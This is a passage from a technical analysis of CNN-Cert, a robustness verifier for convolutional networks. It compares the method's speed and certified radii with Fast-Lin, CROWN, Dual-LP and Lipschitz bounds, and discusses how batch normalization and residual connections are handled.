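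Some of the times are noisy. On the eight-layer network with five filters, dense Fast-Lin took 46 seconds in the ℓ∞ norm, 47 in ℓ2 and 112 in ℓ1. The choice of norm affects only the final formula, a tiny part of the computation, so it can't explain this difference. The ℓ1 time gives CNN-Cert a speed-up of 8.8, but the 3.4 from the other two norms is more believable.

CNN-Cert's own times also vary, from 0.83 to 2.33 seconds per image on the four-layer network across the paper's tables. The slowest run used the ℓ∞ norm, and its time may include compilation, since numba compiles a function the first time a program calls it. A one-off delay of about 14 seconds, averaged over 10 images, would explain why that run took 2.33 seconds per image while the other two norms took about 0.87. The same delay averaged over 100 images would explain why ℓ∞ took 0.98 seconds in a separate run while the other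 norms took about 0.84.

### Measured times against CROWN and Dual-LP

The comparison with CROWN uses the eight-layer network with five filters. With adaptive lines in the ℓ∞ norm, CROWN took 208 seconds and CNN-Cert took 18, making CNN-Cert 11.4 times faster. For sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks, it was between 9 and 11 times faster. With shared-slope lines, it was only 2.5 times faster in ℓ∞. The times listed for CROWN in that case match those of dense Fast-Lin to a hundredth of a second, so they presumably come from the same runs.

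CNN-Cert took about 18 seconds with either kind of line, so the increase in speedup from 2.5 to 11.4 times comes entirely from the baseline, which took 4.5 times as long with adaptive lines. Adaptive lines need two sets of coefficients, which should only double the multiplications. Some of the 11.4-fold speedup is therefore probably due to inefficient CROWN code rather than convolution.

Dual-LP finished only on the four-layer network with five filters. In the ℓ∞ norm it took 853 seconds, against 2.33 for CNN-Cert, which gives the paper's headline speedup of 366. In the other two norms the speedup is about 270. If the 2.33 seconds do include compilation, excluding it would bring the ℓ∞ speedup closer to 1,000. Either way, a method that needs 14 minutes per image on the smallest of the five main test networks isn't practical for larger ones.

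Certification was also faster than attacking. In another set of runs on the same four-layer network, CNN-Cert took 1.3 to 1.7 seconds per image, while the attacks took 4 to 22 seconds.

### Why the lead over sparse matrices shrinks

Sparse Fast-Lin is the fairer baseline, because anyone who unrolls a convolution can store the result as a sparse matrix. CNN-Cert is about 25 times faster than this version on the two-layer network (in the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms), but only 1.2 times faster at eight layers with five filters. At eight layers with 20 filters, CNN-Cert takes 422 seconds and runs at 0.6 times the speed of sparse Fast-Lin. On CIFAR, it runs at 0.7 times the speed of sparse Fast-Lin at seven layers with 20 filters.

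The 25-fold gain at two layers must come from overhead in the sparse version, not from smaller windows. That network needs back-substitution only for the ten class scores, whose windows cover the whole hidden layer, so both methods need the same 304,200 multiplications. The sparse version takes about 1.5 seconds, twice as long as the dense version.

General-purpose sparse formats tend to have this problem. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) explain that these formats assume nonzero entries could be anywhere, and add a high overhead for each one. Their compiler, Neuton, turns a short description of a verifier into code that runs on whole layers, and stores coefficients in blocks that match the layers' structure. Without this format and a set of code rewrites, the same verifiers ran 30 times slower on average.

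CNN-Cert's speedup over sparse Fast-Lin falls from 5.0 at four layers to 1.2 at eight, and the growth of CNN-Cert's windows explains much of this decline. Sparse Fast-Lin's time rises only about fourfold, from roughly 4.4 to 17 seconds. This fits better with skipping only the zeros in the weights, and keeping a coefficient for every neuron of the earlier layer, than with skipping the zero coefficients too. If it skipped both, it would do the same multiplications as CNN-Cert, and its time should rise about 17-fold. If it skips only the zero weights, it would need 42 times as many multiplications as CNN-Cert at four layers but only 14 times as many at eight, because CNN-Cert's windows by then cover a large part of each layer. This threefold drop accounts for most of the fall in speedup.

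Window growth doesn't explain the effect of adding filters, though. Windows are equally wide with 5 or 20 filters, but the lead at four layers falls from 5.0 to 2.1. CNN-Cert's time rises about 20-fold and the sparse version's about 8-fold. Fixed overhead is one plausible cause, since it takes up a smaller share of the sparse version's time as the arrays get larger. The smaller lead at 20 filters may therefore be due more to the two programs than to convolution as a method.

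Later software spends less time on this bookkeeping. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a tool that computes the width and position of every window once and reuses them for other weights and other sets of inputs. This is possible because they depend only on the network's architecture. The same approach would suit the steps of CNN-Cert's bisection, because a new ε changes the coefficients but not the windows. On GPUs, Scepter ran between 12 and 44 times faster on average than Neuton, which repeats the bookkeeping in every run. Part of that gain comes from a compiler that can merge operations when the whole sequence is known in advance.

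### Compared with a forward pass

Boopathy and colleagues write that CNN-Cert has a "similar cost to forward-propagation". This is true of one part of the algorithm, which carries a single class score back to the image through bounding lines that are already known. In the four-layer network, this step takes 268,920 multiplications, slightly fewer than the 293,120 in a forward pass.

The full algorithm needs far more computation. With shared-slope lines, one check of one ε takes 11.5 million multiplications, or about 39 forward passes. Adaptive lines double this, and 15 bisection steps bring the total to nearly 1,200 forward passes. For the eight-layer network with five filters, the same calculation gives about 10,700 forward passes. The ratio grows with m, k and n, because a forward pass takes O(r²mk²n²) time and the direct count for CNN-Cert is larger by a factor of m³k²n.

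The claim seems to go back to Weng and colleagues, who made it only about the final pass, from the output to the image, and described that pass as the main part of Fast-Lin's computation. In the dense version of the four-layer network, however, the final pass accounts for about 0.5% of the multiplications, and the intermediate bounds account for the rest.

CNN-Cert runs in polynomial time, unlike Reluplex, but it is slower than a forward pass, which matters when certifying a whole test set. At 0.87 seconds per image, certifying 10,000 images takes about two and a half hours on the four-layer network. The largest plain network in the paper, a seven-layer CIFAR classifier with 76,400 hidden neurons, needs about 430 seconds per image, or about 50 days for 10,000 images.

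## Certified radii on plain convolutional networks

Besides the speed-ups, Boopathy and colleagues report that CNN-Cert certifies larger radii than Fast-Lin and CROWN. Any larger radius must come from better lines around the activation functions rather than from the convolutional form, because methods that use the same lines reach the same or nearly the same radii. CNN-Cert-Relu and Fast-Lin reach the same radius on the four-layer MNIST network. On the eight-layer network with five filters, the reported ℓ∞ radius is 0.0237 for both CROWN and CNN-Cert-Ada, and 0.0203 for both when the slopes are shared. Their ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii differ by at most 0.0001.

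### The test set-up

The plain networks have two to eight layers, with 5, 10 or 20 filters per layer, each 3 by 3. Boopathy and colleagues trained each network for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), with no attempt to make it robust. They tuned the training settings for validation accuracy, but on their code page they describe the models as "not particularly optimized" for test accuracy, and their results tables list no accuracies.

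As in the timing runs, each result is an average over 10 images with random target classes. The untargeted radius is the smallest of the targeted radii for the nine wrong classes, so a targeted radius is at least as large. The published averages are therefore larger than the average distance an image can move before the network's prediction might change to any other class.

Ten images is a small sample, but it seems adequate here. When Boopathy and colleagues repeated the test on the four-layer network with 100 images, the ℓ∞ radius rose only from 0.0492 to 0.0500. In *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*, Wu and Zhang later ran CNN-Cert on 100 images and reported an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.066 on a four-layer sigmoid network, with a standard deviation of 0.015. With that spread, an average over 10 images would typically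 be off by about 7%. The percentage gain of one method over another should be more reliable, as long as both ran on the same images.

### What adaptive ReLU lines add

CNN-Cert-Ada and Fast-Lin use the same line above the ReLU and differ only in the line below it. For a neuron whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, Fast-Lin's lower line has the same slope as the upper one and leaves an area of u·|l|/2 between itself and the ReLU. The adaptive line leaves min(u, |l|)²/2, which is a fraction min(u, |l|)/max(u, |l|) of Fast-Lin's area. The adaptive rule therefore helps most with neurons that are nearly always on or nearly always off. The two areas are equal for a neuron with range [−1, 1], but with range [−1, 9] the adaptive area is a ninth of Fast-Lin's.

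These are some of the ℓ∞ results. The last column divides the attack distance by the adaptive radius.

| Network | Fast-Lin | CNN-Cert-Ada | Gain | Attack distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 0.0363 | 0.0416 | 15% | 0.1145 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.0406 | 0.0491 | 21% | 0.1488 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 0.0203 | 0.0237 | 17% | 0.1641 | 6.9 |
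| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 0.0112 | 0.0147 | 31% | 0.1706 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers, 5 filters | 0.0063 | 0.0070 | 11% | 0.0241 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers, 20 filters | 0.0020 | 0.0024 | 20% | 0.0200 | 8.3 |

Adaptive lines gave a larger average radius than the shared slope on all 19 plain networks in all three norms, by 11% to 36%. The toy network in which they did worse therefore looks unusual. The largest gain, 36%, was in the ℓ1 norm on the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters. On fully connected networks with 20 neurons per layer and only two or three layers, the gain was 2% to 4%. Zhang and colleagues also found that adaptive lines help more in larger networks. This makes sense because tighter ranges in one layer give tighter lines in the next.

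Even with adaptive lines, the certified radius shrinks as the networks grow. Among the MNIST networks in the table, it falls by almost two thirds, from 0.0416 to 0.0147, while the attack distance rises from 0.1145 to 0.1706. Looser bounds seem a more likely explanation than less robust networks, but the attack distances can't rule out the latter because they are only upper limits on the minimum distortion.

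### Lines around tanh, sigmoid and arctan

These three activation functions are S-shaped, curving upwards (convex) to the left of zero and downwards (concave) to the right. Zhang and colleagues choose lines according to where the range [l, u] lies. If the whole range is positive, the chord, a straight line joining the curve's endpoints at l and u, lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. If the whole range is negative, these positions are reversed.

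When the range includes zero, CROWN's upper line passes through the left endpoint of the curve and is tangent to the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The equation for d has no closed-form solution, so CROWN finds it by binary search. The lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent to the curve at a point d ≤ 0.

If u is small, the upper line may touch the curve only beyond u. That line is still a valid bound, but the chord is then valid too and lies closer to the curve. Zhang and colleagues mention the chord as an alternative in a footnote. According to Wu and Zhang, CNN-Cert, unlike CROWN, uses the chord in this case. They also describe DeepCert, their improved version of CNN-Cert. Whenever one line is the chord, DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to it as the other line.

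For tanh on the range [−2, 0.5], for example, CROWN's upper line touches the curve at about 0.77, beyond the end of the range.

| | Upper line at 0.5 | Lower line at −2 | Lower line at 0.5 | Area between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.49 | −1.89 | 0.46 | 1.20 |
| CNN-Cert | 0.46 | −1.89 | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| DeepCert | 0.46 | −1.35 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| tanh itself | 0.46 | −0.96 | 0.46 | – |

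CROWN and CNN-Cert use the same lower line, which is exact at 0.5 but falls to −1.89 at the other end, although tanh never goes below −1. DeepCert's bounds have some error at both ends but enclose a smaller area.

Boopathy and colleagues compared CNN-Cert with CROWN on eight-layer MNIST networks. With tanh, the ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.0051 under CROWN to 0.0124 under CNN-Cert, and the ℓ1 radius rose from 0.0478 to 0.1719, a 260% gain. The gains were between 62% and 111% with arctan, but only 2% with sigmoid. They attribute these gains to CNN-Cert's more accurate bounding lines.

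In the example above, switching to the chord reduces the area by only about 3%. A gain of 260% must therefore build up over many layers or come from neurons with very different ranges, but the paper doesn't report how much each contributes. The gain is also relative to one implementation of CROWN, since the method itself allows the chord.

DeepCert is stronger evidence that the lines matter, because Wu and Zhang kept CNN-Cert's convolution code and changed only the lines. The radii grew by 1% to 21% on plain convolutional networks and by 76.6% on one residual network. However, the closest line for each neuron isn't always the best for the whole network. FROWN, an extension of CROWN that searches for good lines by gradient descent, certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.111 on the eight-layer sigmoid network, compared with 0.099 for DeepCert. FROWN took about 5,200 seconds per image, while DeepCert took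 16.

The order of the activation functions by certified radius differs between networks. With CNN-Cert's bounding lines, the eight-layer MNIST networks have ℓ∞ radii of 0.0841 for sigmoid, 0.0237 for ReLU, 0.0124 for tanh and 0.0109 for arctan. On a seven-layer CIFAR network, the radii are 0.0083 for arctan, 0.0067 for tanh and 0.0042 for ReLU. Boopathy and colleagues left out the sigmoid version because of its poor accuracy. Each radius belongs to a separately trained network, and the paper gives no attack distances for the curved activations, so a larger radius could mean a more robust network or just a tighter bound.

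One row of these results also seems to be mislabeled. It lists ReLU radii of 0.0063 and 0.0070 for a five-layer MNIST network, but these match the five-layer CIFAR network in the table of ReLU results above. Elsewhere, the paper reports radii of 0.0248 and 0.0305 for the five-layer MNIST network.

### Linear programming does better in some cases

On the four-layer MNIST network with five filters, CNN-Cert-Ada certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0491, 8% larger than Dual-LP's 0.0456, and its lead is the same in the other two norms. This is surprising because the exact optimum of the linear program can't be worse than CNN-Cert's bound if both methods start from the same intermediate bounds. The program includes both σ(y) ≥ 0 and σ(y) ≥ y for each neuron. Multiplying the second constraint by a and the first by 1 − a, then adding them, gives σ(y) ≥ a·y for every slope a between 0 and 1, so the program's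 constraints already imply every lower line that CNN-Cert could use.

Dual-LP therefore probably started from looser intermediate bounds. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways to use linear programs. LP-LAST computes the intermediate bounds by fast back-substitution and solves a linear program only for the final margin. LP-ALL also solves linear programs for every hidden neuron, which takes much more computation. LP-LAST with Fast-Lin's intermediate bounds would certify a radius at least as large as Fast-Lin's, but the radius could be smaller than CNN-Cert-Ada's. Dual-LP's radius of 0.0456 does lie between Fast-Lin's 0.0406 and CNN-Cert-Ada's 0.0491.

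The fully connected networks with 20 neurons per layer also fit this explanation. The two-layer network has only one hidden layer, and the closing formula gives the exact range of each neuron in that layer, so looser ranges do not put Dual-LP at a disadvantage.

| Network | Norm | CNN-Cert-Ada | Dual-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.0371 | 0.0372 |
| 2 layers | ℓ2 | 0.7892 | 0.9312 |
| 2 layers | ℓ1 | 5.4452 | 5.7583 |
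| 3 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.0305 | 0.0308 |
| 3 layers | ℓ2 | 0.6464 | 0.7179 |
| 3 layers | ℓ1 | 4.4258 | 4.5230 |

Dual-LP certifies a radius at least as large as CNN-Cert-Ada's in every row. The radii are nearly equal in ℓ∞, but in ℓ2 CNN-Cert-Ada's is 15% smaller on the two-layer network and 10% smaller on the three-layer one. Weng and colleagues saw the same pattern on their three-layer network of this size. Their strongest linear program certified an ℓ2 radius of 0.7096, compared with 0.4652 for Fast-Lin, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0246, compared with 0.0229.

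Dual-LP finished on only one convolutional network. CNN-Cert's advantage over it on that network doesn't show that single lines generally give tighter bounds than linear programs.

### How far the radii are from the true minimum

On the four-layer network, the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.0491 and the attack distance is 0.1488. If pixel values span a range of 1, as is usual, these are about 13 and 38 grey levels out of 255. The minimum distortion lies somewhere between them.

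Reluplex can compute the exact minimum distortion for the two-layer fully connected network. Boopathy and colleagues report an average of 0.0830, compared with a certified radius of 0.0371 and an attack distance of 0.0871. The attack distance is only 5% above the exact minimum, but the exact minimum is 2.2 times the certified radius, so nearly all of the gap between the attack distance and the certified radius comes from the verifier. Weng and colleagues found a similar two- to threefold gap between exact values and certified radii for Fast-Lin. No exact values exist for the convolutional networks, but these results suggest that much of their gap is also due to loose bounds.

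Better bounding lines could close only part of the gap between certified radii and attack distances. Salman and colleagues showed that Fast-Lin, CROWN and the dual method of Wong and Kolter belong to one family of methods that relax each nonlinear layer separately. For ReLU networks, LP-ALL gives the best result any method in this family can reach, and the same limit applies to CNN-Cert's ReLU bounds. Salman and colleagues computed LP-ALL on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. On ordinarily trained MNIST networks, the attack distances were 1.5 to 5 times the ℓ∞ radii certified with LP-ALL.

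They also measured how many test images a verifier fails to certify at a fixed radius, which is often more useful than an average radius. For a normally trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, fast back-substitution left 35.1% of the images uncertified. LP-ALL reduced this to 26.4%. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit showed that the true figure was between 10.2% and 13.5%.

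The gap also depends on how the network was trained. Wong and Kolter's training method optimises a certified bound directly. On a network of the same size trained this way, fast back-substitution left 18.3% of the images uncertified at a radius of 0.1, close to the exact figure of 14.5%. Boopathy and colleagues tested only ordinarily trained networks, where CNN-Cert's bounds are probably loosest.

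### When a simple Lipschitz bound is better

CNN-Cert's certified radii are much further from the attack distances in the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms than in ℓ∞. On the four-layer network, the attack distance is about 18 times the certified radius in ℓ2 and 43 times in ℓ1, compared with 3 times in ℓ∞.

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. Each layer has an operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change. A ReLU never stretches a change, so the product of the operator norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Dividing the margin at the image by this constant gives a certified radius. Christian Szegedy and colleagues proposed this kind of bound in 2013. Computing it takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, because the margin is the only information about the image that it uses.

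Boopathy and colleagues describe these bounds as very loose. That is true of most of their networks, but not of the smallest one:

| MNIST, 5 filters | Norm | CNN-Cert-Ada | Global Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.0416 | 0.0071 |
| 2 layers | ℓ2 | 0.1572 | 0.2574 |
| 2 layers | ℓ1 | 0.3266 | 0.9868 |
| 3 layers | ℓ2 | 0.2225 | 0.1219 |
| 3 layers | ℓ1 | 0.5061 | 0.1698 |
| 8 layers | ℓ2 | 0.0877 | 0.0017 |

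On the two-layer network, the Lipschitz radius is 64% larger than CNN-Cert's in ℓ2 and three times as large in ℓ1. With three layers, CNN-Cert certifies the larger radius, and with eight, the Lipschitz bound is almost useless. It multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, which assumes that every layer amplifies a perturbation as much as it can. This assumption becomes less realistic with each added layer.

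CNN-Cert can lose in these norms because it computes each neuron's range as if the entire change fell on that neuron's window. In an extreme example, 100 inputs centred at zero each feed one of 100 hidden neurons, so hᵢ = xᵢ, and the margin is 1 − Σσ(hᵢ). In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, any single input can change by up to ε, so every neuron has the range [−ε, ε] and the upper line ½(hᵢ + ε). The constants in these 100 lines add up to 50ε, and the remaining term, ½Σxᵢ, can reach 5ε because its coefficients have a Euclidean length of 5. The proof works only while 55ε < 1, which gives a radius of about 0.018.

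The inputs actually share one budget, so their sum can't exceed 10ε and the true minimum distortion is 0.1. The Lipschitz bound gives this value because the hidden layer has operator norm 1 and the output weights have length 10. In the ℓ1 norm, the lines certify about 0.020, while the Lipschitz bound again gives the true value, 1. In the ℓ∞ norm, all the inputs can reach ε at the same time, and both methods give the exact answer, 0.01.

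The published radii show signs of the same effect. A first-layer neuron in the MNIST networks takes nine pixels as input. For nine weights, the sum of absolute values is at most three times the Euclidean length, so the neuron's range over an ℓ2 ball is at least a third as wide as over an ℓ∞ ball of equal radius. If these ranges limit the certificate, the certified ℓ2 radius should be only a few times the ℓ∞ radius. On the two-, four- and eight-layer networks it is 3.6 to 3.8 times as large, while the attack distances differ by a factor of 18 to 23. In the two-layer fully connected network, where every hidden neuron takes the whole image as input, the certified ℓ2 radius is 21 times the ℓ∞ radius, close to the factor of 22 between the attack distances.

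This would also explain why the Lipschitz bound doesn't give the larger radius on fully connected networks. On a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues report an ℓ2 radius of 0.402 for the Lipschitz bound and 0.633 for Fast-Lin. For a shallow convolutional network, it makes sense to compute both bounds and keep the larger one, since both are valid and the Lipschitz bound takes almost no time to compute.

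## Batch normalization and residual connections

Most modern image classifiers also contain residual connections and batch normalization, which rescales each channel. Both operations are linear in a trained network, so CNN-Cert can propagate bounds through them without making the bounds looser. The certified radii of networks with these operations still differ considerably from those of plain networks.

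### A fixed scale and shift

During training, a batch normalization layer processes a small batch of images at a time. For each channel it subtracts the batch mean, divides by the batch standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number τ. After training, the layer replaces the batch mean and variance with running averages μ and v that it collected along the way. It then turns an input y into

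γ · (y − μ)/√(v + e) + τ

where e is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All of these numbers are now fixed, so the layer computes g·y + d, with g = γ/√(v + e) and d = τ − g·μ. Boopathy and colleagues use this line as both the upper and the lower bound of the layer.

The learned γ can be negative, which makes the scale g negative too. Back-substitution needs no special rule for this, because the verifier multiplies its coefficients by g and checks their signs only at the next activation it reaches. If the verifier passes intervals forward instead, a negative g swaps the lower and upper limits.

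When the normalization directly follows a convolution, it can disappear into the filter:

W′(z; i, k) = g(z) · W(z; i, k) and b′(z) = g(z) · b(z) + d(z)

The folded network is an ordinary convolutional network that computes the same function as the original, so all the earlier formulas apply to it. Folding also works when the normalization comes just before a convolution, but with zero padding the folded bias differs between the edge and the middle of the image, because the normalization adds the shift d to the input values and not to the zeros in the border.

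Folding happens once per network, so normalization should add no time per image. In the published runs, however, the normalized four-layer MNIST network took about 2.4 seconds per image, while the plain one took 1.3 to 1.7. The difference may come from the code, since Boopathy and colleagues provide one program for networks with only convolution and pooling and a more general one for everything else. The normalized network presumably needed the general one.

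All of this depends on the fixed averages. If a layer computed its statistics from the current batch, changing one image would also change the divisor, and the operation would no longer be linear. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) study that case in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* and prove that a network's sensitivity to its input can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and so preserves lengths. Their proof compares two nearly identical batches, one of which is rank-deficient (some of its columns are combinations of the others), and shows that repeated normalization drives them apart. Fixed averages remove this mechanism, so it can't explain the certificates of a trained classifier.

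### The normalized network has a much smaller radius

Boopathy and colleagues certified the four-layer MNIST network with five filters per layer in two versions, with and without batch normalization. These are the results with adaptive lines:

| Norm | Version | Certified radius | Attack distance | Radius as a share of attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | plain | 0.0492 | 0.1488 | 33% |
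| ℓ∞ | normalized | 0.0105 | 0.0785 | 13% |
| ℓ2 | plain | 0.1794 | 3.1407 | 5.7% |
| ℓ2 | normalized | 0.0333 | 0.8678 | 3.8% |
| ℓ1 | plain | 0.3363 | 14.4516 | 2.3% |
| ℓ1 | normalized | 0.0604 | 6.1088 | 1.0% |

In the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius is 4.7 times smaller with batch normalization, while the attack distance is only 1.9 times smaller. So the normalized network is probably less robust, and the ratio of attack distance to certified radius is about 2.5 times larger. Boopathy and colleagues mention that the smaller radius may help show how architecture affects certified robustness, but don't explain why it is smaller.

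The normalization step itself adds no looseness, so the cause must be in the trained weights and the ranges they produce at the ReLUs. This is an inference, since the paper reports neither.

A single neuron illustrates one way this could happen. If its input y lies between 2 and 4 for every image in the perturbation ball, the ReLU is always on and the verifier treats it exactly. Inserting a normalization with mean 3, standard deviation 0.5, γ = 1 and τ = 0 before the ReLU changes the ReLU's input to 2y − 6, which ranges from −2 to 2. The verifier then has to enclose the ReLU between two lines, and when the ReLU's input is zero, the upper line is 1 above the true output.

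The shift causes the harm here. A positive scale g alone changes nothing, because σ(g·y) = g·σ(y) and g can be absorbed into the next filter. But normalization centres each channel's values on τ, which usually starts at zero. For a given image, more neurons may then have values close to zero, where a small perturbation is enough to change their sign. Counting the neurons whose ranges include zero, in both networks and at the same ε, would test this explanation directly.

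There is better evidence that networks with batch normalization are less robust in themselves. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained the same architectures with and without batch normalization. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, normalization raised the accuracy of an eight-layer network from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack from 27% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the same attack was 53% without normalization and 36% with it. For four pretrained ImageNet architectures, top-5 accuracy under attack was about 9 to 11 percentage points lower in the normalized versions.

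*Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, a 2020 paper, reports the same effect for other kinds of normalization. It attributes this to normalized networks learning to rely more on features that predict the class well but are easy to disturb. Both papers measured attacks rather than certificates, so they help explain the shorter attack distance but not the wider gap.

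A difference between just two trained networks could also be due to chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images that a verifier could certify at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, with a mean of 54%.

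This can result from small differences in radius, because the certified share falls very steeply with ε in that experiment. It averaged 82% at 0.006 and 22% at 0.008, so most of the certified radii must lie within a narrow band. If seeds matter about as much for the networks of Boopathy and colleagues, they are unlikely to account for a factor of 4.7, though other differences in training might.

### A suspicious Lipschitz bound

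The simple Lipschitz bound, which divides the margin by the product of the layers' norms, gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.3023 on the normalized network, about nine times CNN-Cert's 0.0333. Its ℓ1 radius is also larger, at 0.1053 compared with CNN-Cert's 0.0604.

If the ℓ2 figure is right, it implies larger certified radii than CNN-Cert's in all three norms. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by at most ε produces a change of Euclidean length at most √784·ε = 28ε. An ℓ2 radius of 0.3023 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0108, slightly more than CNN-Cert's 0.0105. It also guarantees an ℓ1 radius of 0.3023, because the Euclidean length of a change never exceeds the sum of its absolute values.

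Lipschitz bounds can beat CNN-Cert on very shallow convolutional networks, so this is possible, but the bound would be surprisingly tight. The ℓ2 attack distance here is only 2.9 times the Lipschitz radius, compared with 10 times on the plain two-layer network and 64 times on the plain four-layer network.

One likely cause is how the baseline handled normalization. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) shows that each normalization layer contributes a factor to the product equal to the largest |g| among its channels. Without this factor, the result is meaningless. If we multiply all the weights and biases of a convolution by 0.1, its running mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, and the normalized output stays the same apart from the effect of e. But the norm of the convolution is ten times smaller, so a product without the normalization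 factor would give a radius ten times larger for the same network.

Training can produce a similar effect. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports experiments in which the norm of the normalization layer grew as the researchers forced down the norm of the preceding convolution.

The omission wouldn't need to be large. If the network has three normalization layers, an average factor of 2.1 in each would bring the ℓ2 radius down to CNN-Cert's. Boopathy and colleagues explain on their code page that the Lipschitz baseline runs on a fully connected version of the network, but they don't explain how the conversion treats normalization.

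Another possible error affects only the ℓ2 norm. Programs often estimate a layer's ℓ2 norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Until the method converges, the estimate is too low, which makes the radius too large. But the ℓ1 norm has an exact formula, and the Lipschitz radius is larger for that norm too, so this error alone wouldn't explain the results.

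The figure of 0.3023 shouldn't count as a certificate until someone folds the normalization into the filters and recomputes the norms. This would also give a better bound than multiplying separate factors. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) points out that a normalization and the linear layer before it can share one joint constant. Suppose a layer multiplies one channel by 10 and another by 1, and the normalization then scales them by 0.1 and 1. The separate norms are 10 and 1, so their product is 10, but the combined layer has norm 1.

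### How a shortcut enters the bound

In a residual block, the input takes two routes to the output. One is a branch with two convolutions and an activation between them, and the other is a shortcut that passes the input on unchanged. In the notation of Boopathy and colleagues,

Φʳ⁺¹ = Wʳ⁺¹ ∗ Φʳ + bʳ⁺¹

Φʳ⁺² = Wʳ⁺² ∗ σ(Φʳ⁺¹) + bʳ⁺² + Φʳ

The first two terms of the second line are an activation followed by a convolution, for which the verifier already has an upper bound with coefficients A and a constant B. The shortcut stays as it is:

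Φʳ⁺² ≤ A ∗ Φʳ⁺¹ + B + Φʳ

Next, the verifier inserts the first equation and collects everything that multiplies Φʳ:

Φʳ⁺² ≤ (A ∗ Wʳ⁺¹ + I) ∗ Φʳ + A ∗ bʳ⁺¹ + B

Here I is the identity kernel, which returns its input. It has a 1 at the neuron's own position and channel and zeros everywhere else. The lower bound has the same form, with its own A and B and the same I.

With two 3-by-3 filters, each output neuron depends on a 5-by-5 window in every channel of the block's input. The shortcut adds 1 to the coefficient at the centre of the window in one channel, which takes one addition per neuron and does not widen the window. The block's input and output must have the same shape, so such blocks normally use padding.

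The verifier adds the branch's coefficients a to the shortcut's coefficients s before it computes the worst case over inputs. If Φʳ is the image itself, the merged bound allows for a change of ε‖a + s‖ in the dual norm. Bounding the two routes separately would allow for ε‖a‖ + ε‖s‖, which is never smaller and is larger whenever the coefficients partly cancel. This is because separate bounds assume a different worst-case image for each route, although both routes receive the same image.

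Deeper in the network, Φʳ is usually the output of another ReLU, and the verifier again adds the coefficients before choosing a line. If the branch contributes a coefficient of −0.6 to an upper bound and the shortcut contributes 1, the sum is 0.4, so the verifier uses only the upper line of that ReLU, with weight 0.4.

### A block with one neuron

A minimal example is the residual block z = x − σ(x) for x between −1 and 1. Its branch is a ReLU with an outgoing weight of −1. When x is positive, the branch cancels the skip connection and z = 0, and when x is negative, the branch outputs 0 and z = x, so the true range of z is [−1, 0].

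The upper line of the ReLU is 0.5x + 0.5, so z ≥ x − 0.5x − 0.5 = 0.5x − 0.5, which is never below −1, the exact minimum of z. Because the ReLU has a negative weight, the upper bound on z uses the ReLU's lower line a·x. The branch then has coefficient −a and the shortcut adds 1, so z ≤ (1 − a)·x. With a = 1 the coefficients cancel and the bound is 0, the exact maximum of z. With the shared slope of 0.5, the bound is 0.5.

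If the branch adds its output instead of subtracting it, the block computes x + σ(x), whose true range is [−1, 2]. The table gives the bounds for both blocks.

| Method | x − σ(x) | x + σ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [−1, 0] | [−1, 2] |
| Merged coefficients, lower slope 1 | [−1, 0] | [−2, 2] |
| Merged coefficients, shared slope 0.5 | [−1, 0.5] | [−1.5, 2] |
| Merged coefficients, lower slope 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 2] |
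| Routes bounded separately | [−2, 1] | [−1, 2] |

Merging helps a lot when the routes oppose each other, because it lets their contributions cancel. It doesn't help when they reinforce each other, because separate bounds are already exact.

The best slope also differs between the two columns. The adaptive rule can't account for this because it depends only on the neuron's own range. On [−1, 1] it gives a slope of 0, the worst choice for x − σ(x). On [−1, 1.01] it would give 1, the worst choice for x + σ(x).

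A Lipschitz bound can't account for the cancellation either. The rule in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* bounds a residual block's Lipschitz constant by 1 plus the product of the constants in its branch. For x − σ(x), this gives 2, although the true constant is 1.

### A shortcut with its own convolution

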